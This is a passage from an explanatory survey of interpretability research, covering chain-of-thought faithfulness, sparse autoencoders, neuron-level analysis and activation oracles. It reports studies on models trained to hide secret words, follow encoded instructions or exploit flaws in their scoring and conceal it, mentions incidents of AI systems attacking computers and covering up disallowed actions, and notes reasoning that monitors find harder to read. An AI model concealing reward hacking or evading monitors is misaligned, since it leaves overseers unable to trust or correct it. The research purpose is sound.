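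These figures come from favourable conditions. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to get them to use the clues, and it acknowledges that the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more. False alarms would also matter more if clue use were rare. If only 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would correctly flag about 10 runs and wrongly flag about 38 others.

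METR's result is compatible with the findings on loans. A model needs written steps to decode a difficult clue, but it can react to an applicant's religion without them. Reasoning text is therefore good evidence about long calculations and plans, but much weaker evidence about what influences a quick judgement.

### Testing and training self-explanations

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by altering it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* cuts the text off after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If the first two of ten sentences produce the same answer as the full text, the other eight probably did not help determine it. Those eight could still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, because it might have done the same calculation internally.

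*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes three conditions for faithful reasoning: it should be sufficient to determine the answer, it should capture everything relevant in the prompt, and changing it should change the answer. Suppose a language model applies the lender's formula and writes that 2 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 4, which is below 5, so the applicant is refused. If someone changes the 4 to a 6 and the model still refuses, its answer came directly from the prompt and not through the reasoning.

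These conditions can miss a bias that affects the reasoning itself. For example, an applicant's religion might make the model write about a debt ratio more leniently, and this text might then determine the approval. The information would have flowed through the chain of thought as it should, even though the text never mentions religion.

A natural test of a justification given after an answer is whether it lets someone predict what the model will do next. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain to send to a cardiologist the same day. A simple rule gives 1 point for an abnormal ECG, 1 for raised troponin (a sign of heart damage) and ½ for age over 65, subtracts 1 if there is a clear non-cardiac cause, and sends anyone with at least 2. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG has 1.5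 points, so everyone can see that a raised troponin result would change the decision. A chatbot with the same information gives a sensible rationale, but when the doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, it gives a reply that nobody can check, that this depends on the overall picture.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tried to train models to answer such questions correctly. They had an AI agent search ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, edit the prompts and measure the effects. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B explained code that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11, but wrote that the range was 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the code's two parameters, "max" and "min", had apparently misled it, because it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts when the agent renamed them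 "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to write yes-or-no questions that asked a model whether a given edit would change its behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. Because the correct answers come from measurements, nobody has to judge which explanation sounds right.

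Earlier training mostly used planted hints, and the gains did not carry over well. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points with hints but by only 2 on more general questions. The training by Karvonen and colleagues worked more broadly. Their models became substantially better at predicting the effects of edits in new cases, including prompts from a different source. They also became substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, a test the training had not used.

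A model's yes-or-no prediction of whether an edit would change its answer is of limited use by itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and check. An open-ended explanation would be more useful, since it could name a cause that nobody had thought to test, but training models to write these gave mixed results. Even when a model's predictions improve, it may have learned only which kinds of edit usually matter, as an outside observer with enough examples could, rather than how to observe its own computation.

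## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Feature attribution scores show which words in a prompt the output depended on, but not the steps in between, and a large language model performs many such steps across dozens of layers. For example, the scores could not have revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Both numbers matter to the answer, so both should get high scores whether the model carries a 1 or combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit. To study the steps themselves, researchers look at the model's activations.

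A neuron is a single unit in one of a network's layers, and its activation is one number. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) points out that researchers can record every neuron's activation, silence or stimulate any neuron, and test the network on any input, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But the activations are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers who know only that this neuron is active can therefore tell little about what the model is processing.

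The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few features are present at a time. Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent mixing by training networks in which few neurons could be active at once, but the neurons remained mixed. They explain why with an example in which four equally common features each predict a different next word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the average prediction error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it detects the first two together, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues then turned to a post-hoc method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the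 activations of a finished model as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three features. Korean text produces activations in the direction (1, 0), web requests in the direction (0, 1) and citations in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) could then mean 3 units of Korean text and 4 of web requests, or 5 units of citations, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). An SAE selects the description with less total feature activity, which here is citations, with 5 units rather than 7.

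The encoder calculates how active each feature is. Leaving out an offset that many SAEs subtract first, the activity of feature i is

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where x is the list of activations and the weights wᵢ and bᵢ are learned. In the example, an encoder could use

- Korean text: ReLU(x₁ − 0.75x₂)
- web requests: ReLU(x₂ − 1.33x₁)
- citations: ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 12.5)

For the activations (3, 4), these give 0, 0 and 5. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity:

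x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Here that is 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly (3, 4). Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases with the features' total activity. Both descriptions of (3, 4) have no reconstruction error, but the penalty is 7λ for Korean text plus web requests and only 5λ for citations. Instead of using a penalty, some newer SAEs keep the k most active features and set the rest to zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses this TopK version on a model trained on brain recordings.

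If a single citation feature can account for the activations produced by a web request containing Korean text, a sparse autoencoder will represent that input as a citation, because it is trained to use few features. This method gives the correct description only if the model's own features are sparse.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and mainly studied one with 4,096.

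### Labelling a feature and switching it on or off

Training an SAE requires no labels, so each feature starts as an unnamed direction. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. Because there are thousands of features, a language model usually writes the labels. Researchers can score a label by giving it to another model and checking how well that model predicts which new texts activate the feature.

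A label based on a feature's strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones. The feature may also fail to activate when the concept is present, so someone who uses a "harmful request" feature as an alarm would miss the harmful requests that don't activate it.

Interventions test whether a feature does what its label suggests. To switch a feature off, researchers subtract its contribution from the activations and run the rest of the model. Without its "Korean text" feature, a model should become less likely to continue in Korean. To switch a feature on, they set its activity high. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the best-known case, a version of Claude in which Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high level. The model then brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. Such a test shows that a feature can affect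 the output, but not that the model uses it in ordinary conversation or that the SAE has found all the features the model uses.

Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single metric for whether an SAE was working, like prediction error for a classifier, but found none that was satisfactory. Later researchers have tested SAEs against random networks, one another and simpler methods.

### Random networks and random features

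The randomization test for saliency maps has a counterpart for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with weights randomized in several ways. They then had a language model label the features and scored the labels. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and reconstruction quality was also similar.

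A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives real text. Each word enters as its own list of numbers, and random layers may preserve this structure. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "river" and can be accurately labeled "the word river". Heap and colleagues consider this one possible explanation. Another is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. In either case, the label is accurate but describes nothing the network has learned. The result is stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs, since features from a trained network may be more abstract even if their labels score no better. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness directly and always including a random network for comparison.

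*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes the SAE instead of the model. It first tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, so that the features they find can be checked against the true ones. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. This can happen when some features are much more common than others. If 8 features out of 100 produce most of the variation, an SAE that finds only those 8 can reconstruct the activations well, but it misses the rarer features that would interest a developer looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

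The paper uses activations from real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which either the features' directions or their activity patterns stay random. The table gives the best-known results, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying texts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
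| Changing one property of the output and not others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

When each classification used five features, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with frozen parts did 3–8% worse than trained ones. An SAE whose directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points did as well as a trained ReLU SAE.

These baselines are only partly random, because the parts that are not frozen still learn. An encoder trained to work with random directions can learn to detect something real. But if the decoder's directions were the model's own units of computation, replacing them with random ones should make the results on these tests much worse, and it makes them only slightly worse.

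### Two SAEs trained on the same activations

If an SAE recovered the features a model uses, repeating training should recover the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

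The same problem appeared in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than the newer TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity.

A feature that appears in one SAE but not another can still be accurate. One SAE may have a feature for cars while another has separate features for taxis and racing cars, and both can describe the activations correctly. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. If an auditor finds no feature related to deception in one SAE, that is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, because an SAE trained with another seed might have such a feature.

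### Comparison with simple probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. The usual kind is logistic regression, which calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)),

where p is the probability that the property is present. Unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless. It is also very cheap to train and run.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, compared probes that use SAE features with ordinary probes that use a model's activations. They trained the probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training), and then tested them on kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. They expected SAEs to help because an ordinary probe can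 use any pattern in thousands of activations, including accidental ones, whereas a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up something irrelevant.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using only the best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar jailbreaks but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This probe also did worse on new jailbreaks, so the SAE had probably discarded information about harmful intent before anyone chose which features to use.

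Harmful intent is only one concept, and a probe may do unusually well on it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison on 113 datasets, looking for conditions that might favour SAEs, such as few training examples, a rare class, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. In each condition, probes built on SAE features did worse on average than logistic regression on the original activations. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the lead researchers describe these results as substantially more negative than those in one of their earlier posts.

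DeepMind's team reduced its basic research on SAEs after this and other disappointing results. Both studies show that a meaningful label doesn't make a feature the best detector of the thing it names, though neither shows that SAE features are meaningless. A developer who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples should therefore start with a probe.

### Looking for concepts nobody has named

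The main defence of SAEs is that, unlike probes, they can help someone who does not know what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. They argue that the distinction explains most of the conflicting evidence, because the negative results mainly concern known concepts.

One of their examples is a method for generating hypotheses about text, which several of them developed earlier in 2025. Suppose the editors of a news site know which headlines attracted more clicks but not why. The researchers use a language model to turn each headline into a list of numbers, train an SAE on these lists, and select the features that best predict clicks. A language model then describes each selected feature in words, such as "expresses surprise". Each description is a hypothesis the researchers can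 test on new headlines. They don't need to think of "surprise" beforehand, as they would to label examples for a probe.

Differences between seeds do less harm when SAEs are used to suggest hypotheses. If another SAE suggests different ones, researchers can test those too, and the evidence for each comes from the new headlines rather than the SAE. But a successful hypothesis about what makes readers click does not establish how the language model works.

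The addition of 36 and 59 is closer to that aim. The Anthropic researchers traced it with a relative of the SAE that imitates what a layer does, rather than only reconstructing its activations. They found a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that they had not specified in advance, and a probe for carrying the 1 would not have led them to that feature.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two discovery tasks: finding misleading correlations in a dataset and identifying poor-quality datasets. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods that did not use them achieved similar results. However, both tasks began with labelled data, so they did not test SAEs on unlabelled data, where they should help most.

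### The renewed case for single neurons

Researchers developed SAEs because they believed that neurons were too mixed to interpret. In 2026, several groups challenged that belief. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's neurons provide as sparse a set of features as an SAE does, and used them to trace which units cause an output. Using neurons also avoids the seed problem, because they are already part of the model and no second network has to be trained.

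In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the much broader claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. That evidence included the image network InceptionV1, which had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When Cammarata applied architectural improvements that later became standard, without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

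For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of an earlier meaning. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

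Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to red campaign hats and to people around him. Someone who wants to know how the neuron developed can reasonably call these one job, but someone using it as a detector for Trump would get false alarms.

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using a description, another model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy,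 because a random text rarely mentions the neuron's subject, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replies that these sparsity figures come from one model. The pseudonymous post reports tests of 23 open models, each with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but because the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting it, their rule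 kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 8%.

Cammarata's claim is compatible with these results, because 286,000 neurons could each have one clear function. But the results limit how useful the claim is for explaining an output. Reading 286,000 accurate labels for every token is impractical, and an explanation would also have to describe how the neurons combine.

The choice of texts may also matter, because a description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual inputs that safety researchers care about most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for the same tests to be run on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns a model must learn from the prompt.

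### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers usually label a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at the neuron's effects instead. In the layers they study, a neuron adds the same list of numbers whatever the text, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that passes from layer to layer. A neuron with many triggers could therefore still have a limited set of effects.

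One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on the inputs that activate the neuron did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap use this approach to answer three objections to studying neurons:

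- Neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.
- The way a network represents a concept may change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- Facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

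The 1% figure depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool they used to read the neurons' outputs. The lens averages how a small change in a layer's activations affects later outputs, over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions corrupts the average, and propose an improved version of the lens. A concept that the lens reads badly could be missing from the count.

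In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap test neurons on practical tasks and get results similar to those for SAEs. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for discovery, helping an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through extra training. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

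### Anthropic's change of priorities

The argument over SAEs and neurons is about which units are best for a complete account of a model. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to promote SAEs, no longer had such an account as its main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

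One reason is that fully describing a model has proved difficult. The others concern recent model behavior, including incidents Lindsey mentions in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led to the particular action, and they cannot wait for a full description of the model.

Written reasoning is also becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors have to rely more on activations as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

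Anthropic is still developing SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) introduced a version that works on whole turns of a conversation, and called SAEs a valuable tool. But the team has had more success with tools that translate activations directly into text. It already uses these tools in monitors, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

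## Translating a model's internal activity into text

Anthropic's monitors include language models that describe another model's internal activity, though Anthropic does not yet trust them as the main line of defence. The describing model receives activations recorded from a target model and writes about them in ordinary language. An auditor can then ask it whether the target is hiding something, instead of training a probe for each property or labelling thousands of features. The technique is new, and researchers are still testing how reliable it is. Because the describing model is as fluent as any other language model, it can write a convincing answer without using the activations at all.

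### Training on questions with known answers

To train a describing model, researchers need activations paired with correct answers, but usually nobody knows what an activation represents. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, solves this by giving the target model a known attribute. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a commercial language model writes a control prompt that gives the target the attribute, along with a question and answer about it. If the prompt tells the target to talk like a pirate, the question might be about its tone. The researchers record the target's activations and train a second model, usually a copy of the target, to answer the question from them.

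Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describing models on a wider range of tasks. A prompt for one of these oracles contains a layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation and a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, the software adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0, 2) gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 20) gives the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of the recorded activation but not its size.

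The roughly one million training examples were of three kinds:

- LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations, which need no labels because the answer is in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracles could find information that further training had put into a target model. They used 20 versions of the model Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model. It named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When another target model had secretly followed an encoded instruction, the oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared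 with 52% for the best such method.

Methods that use only prompts were also competitive. In the best one, the target model completed a sentence beginning "The secret is", and the oracles matched or beat this method on only two of the three kinds of secret tested.

### What the text alone gives away

Suppose a target model is given a text about the United States, and the describing model correctly names the dollar as the country's currency. The describing model may have extracted "dollar" from the target's activations, or it may have extracted only "United States" and supplied the currency based on its own training.

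Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with a text-only baseline, giving a language model the original text and the question but no activations. On six kinds of fact, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% from the text alone, the same as a describing model trained by the LatentQA method. For Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline did better, with 68% against 61%. These tests therefore provide no evidence that the describing models revealed anything beyond the input.

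Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method scored 82% on the currency questions, compared with 79% for the describing model. The describing model could also be reconstructing the input internally, in which case an auditor would learn only what the target model had read.

To separate what the two models knew, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin when the prompt did not state it.

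| What the target had learned | Text only | From activations |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the people's names | 36% | 72% |
| The same details, shuffled between people | 2% | 3% |
| Invented names and countries | 0% | 0% |

The describing model did well only when a name suggested the answer. With the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled details the target model had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names.

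The opposite error also occurred. When the describing model had learned facts about invented people that the target had not, it gave answers matching those facts in 12–45% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but a faithful description of the target could not have contained the facts.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their broader training. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% for an untrained describing model to about 14%, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. They argue that the low scores may be partly due to the target models. These models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not have firmly represented the facts. Still, a describing model that is right 14% of the time is of little use to an auditor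 who cannot tell which answers are right.

A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes only the information given to the target. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a target either a complete problem, such as one stating a pool's length and width, or a problem missing necessary information. They found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred naturally in the target's reasoning in both cases. An oracle that used the activations should have distinguished the two cases, but the tested oracle classified both the same way for 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified what was missing.

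In another test, they asked an oracle about topics that Chinese models are trained to avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. It sometimes gave more information without any activations than with them. The oracle was a copy of the target, so it already contained the facts, and its extra training had apparently weakened the censorship.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that some of the poor results come from how researchers use the oracles. On a test of whether a target was deferring to its user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and it scored 0.83 on a measure that uses these probabilities, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Oracles were also better at explaining why a target was about to change its mind when they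 were given activations from the last 50 tokens instead of just one. The average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5, above the text-only baseline.

Bauer and colleagues also blame LatentQA's training questions. Many of the answers may not be recoverable from the activations, so training rewards guessing. To replace these questions, they have a language model split a target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The answer should be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly present in the activations from that part. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is 0. They describe the gain in capability as marginal but say the new oracles are much less vague.

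Repeated sampling can identify the more reliable answers. On a version of the secret-word task, 46.6% of an oracle's single answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer, which leaves about 183 correct answers per 1,000 cases instead of 466. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that it is better to have the oracle score each possible answer if the auditor can list them beforehand.

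### Reconstructing the activation from its description

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers someone already knows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that avoids this requirement by training two copies of the target model together. One describes an activation in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The reconstruction provides a training signal, so no one has to know what the activation means.

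Both copies first learn from summaries of text written by another Claude model. In each later training step, the describing copy writes several descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The other copy learns to make better reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

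If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The Claude models' autoencoders started at an FVE of about 0.3–0.4 and reached 0.6–0.8.

The two copies could get a high FVE by using a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions also sometimes quote the input, which can help reconstruction without revealing much about the model.

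A description can also contain false claims and still allow a good reconstruction. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

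Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by having a language model reward true statements and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that after the first 100 training steps, descriptions became worse at revealing how a target model was solving a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction kept improving.

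### What a sound test needs

A sound test needs a fact that is absent from the text, a known right answer, a baseline that is given only the text, and an intervention on the activations. The secret-word task meets most of these conditions. The researchers know each word because they trained the target model to hide it, and the prompt doesn't contain it. If all 20 targets receive the same prompt, a model given only the text cannot average better than 1 in 20, or 5%. The oracle averages 21%, which is evidence that it gets information from the activations.

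Showing that a fact is absent from the text is harder when a capable reader could infer it. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, the model did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The descriptions therefore conveyed information that the model had represented but could not report well. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. A text-only baseline that uses a weak reader can make a describing model seem to reveal more than it does.

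An intervention tests whether the target model uses what a description of its activations mentions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the description mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the new line ended with "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd.

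That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment makes this explanation less plausible, because its edit did not name the numbers the model chose. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting difference to the activations made odd numbers more common than adding a random change did.

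The describing model's own knowledge can still undermine an impressive result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The agent could find the root cause without access to the training data when it used an autoencoder, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the autoencoder began as a copy of the investigated model, so it had already learned about those flaws.

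One solution is to use a describing model made before the target acquired its secret, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracles. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that this is feasible for autoencoders too, since one trained for the original model reconstructed the activations of lightly modified versions almost as well.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. A concept may be present even if the oracle's output doesn't mention it, so failing to find a secret is weaker evidence than finding one.

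### Behaviour that nobody planted

In the August 2026 study that renamed "max" and "min" in a piece of code, Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether activation tools help explain ordinary behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a target model's conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour, either from the text alone or with help from an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions.

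The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. A planted secret is easier to find because it appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often in the prompt, among many details that had no effect.

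Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other methods. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

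This is a success, but the August study suggests the tool may not have been necessary. Two older Claude models were given only a description of the behaviour. One included the correct cause in its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and the other did so in 6 of 10. Three of the study's four researchers work at Anthropic and had helped develop the autoencoders.

Anthropic also uses the tools for questions that have no known answer, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a conversation if any of 50 descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions but more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Making the test prompts more realistic never increased the rate and often lowered it. The researchers conclude that the rate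 is useful for comparing evaluations, but that a rate of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

Describing every token also becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes about 500 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average activation over a stretch of text instead. This helped reveal made-up facts, which affected the activations throughout the invented passage. However, it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mostly at the start of the reply.

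## Explaining long outputs and the actions of AI agents

Long texts are also hard to explain with feature attribution. SHAP, LIME and gradients each explain one number, such as a credit score, in terms of a fixed list of inputs. A language model's answer can contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability. An AI agent, a system in which a language model plans and uses tools to complete a task, may write many such texts, search the web and change a database before it finishes. Anyone explaining the result first has to decide which number to explain and what counts as an input.

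### Which output and which features

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about refunds. The model reads 20 passages from the shop's documents and writes a paragraph that includes "within 30 days". One could explain the probability of the token "30" or of the whole paragraph. The two explanations can differ, because a passage about the shop's friendly tone may affect most of the wording but not the number.

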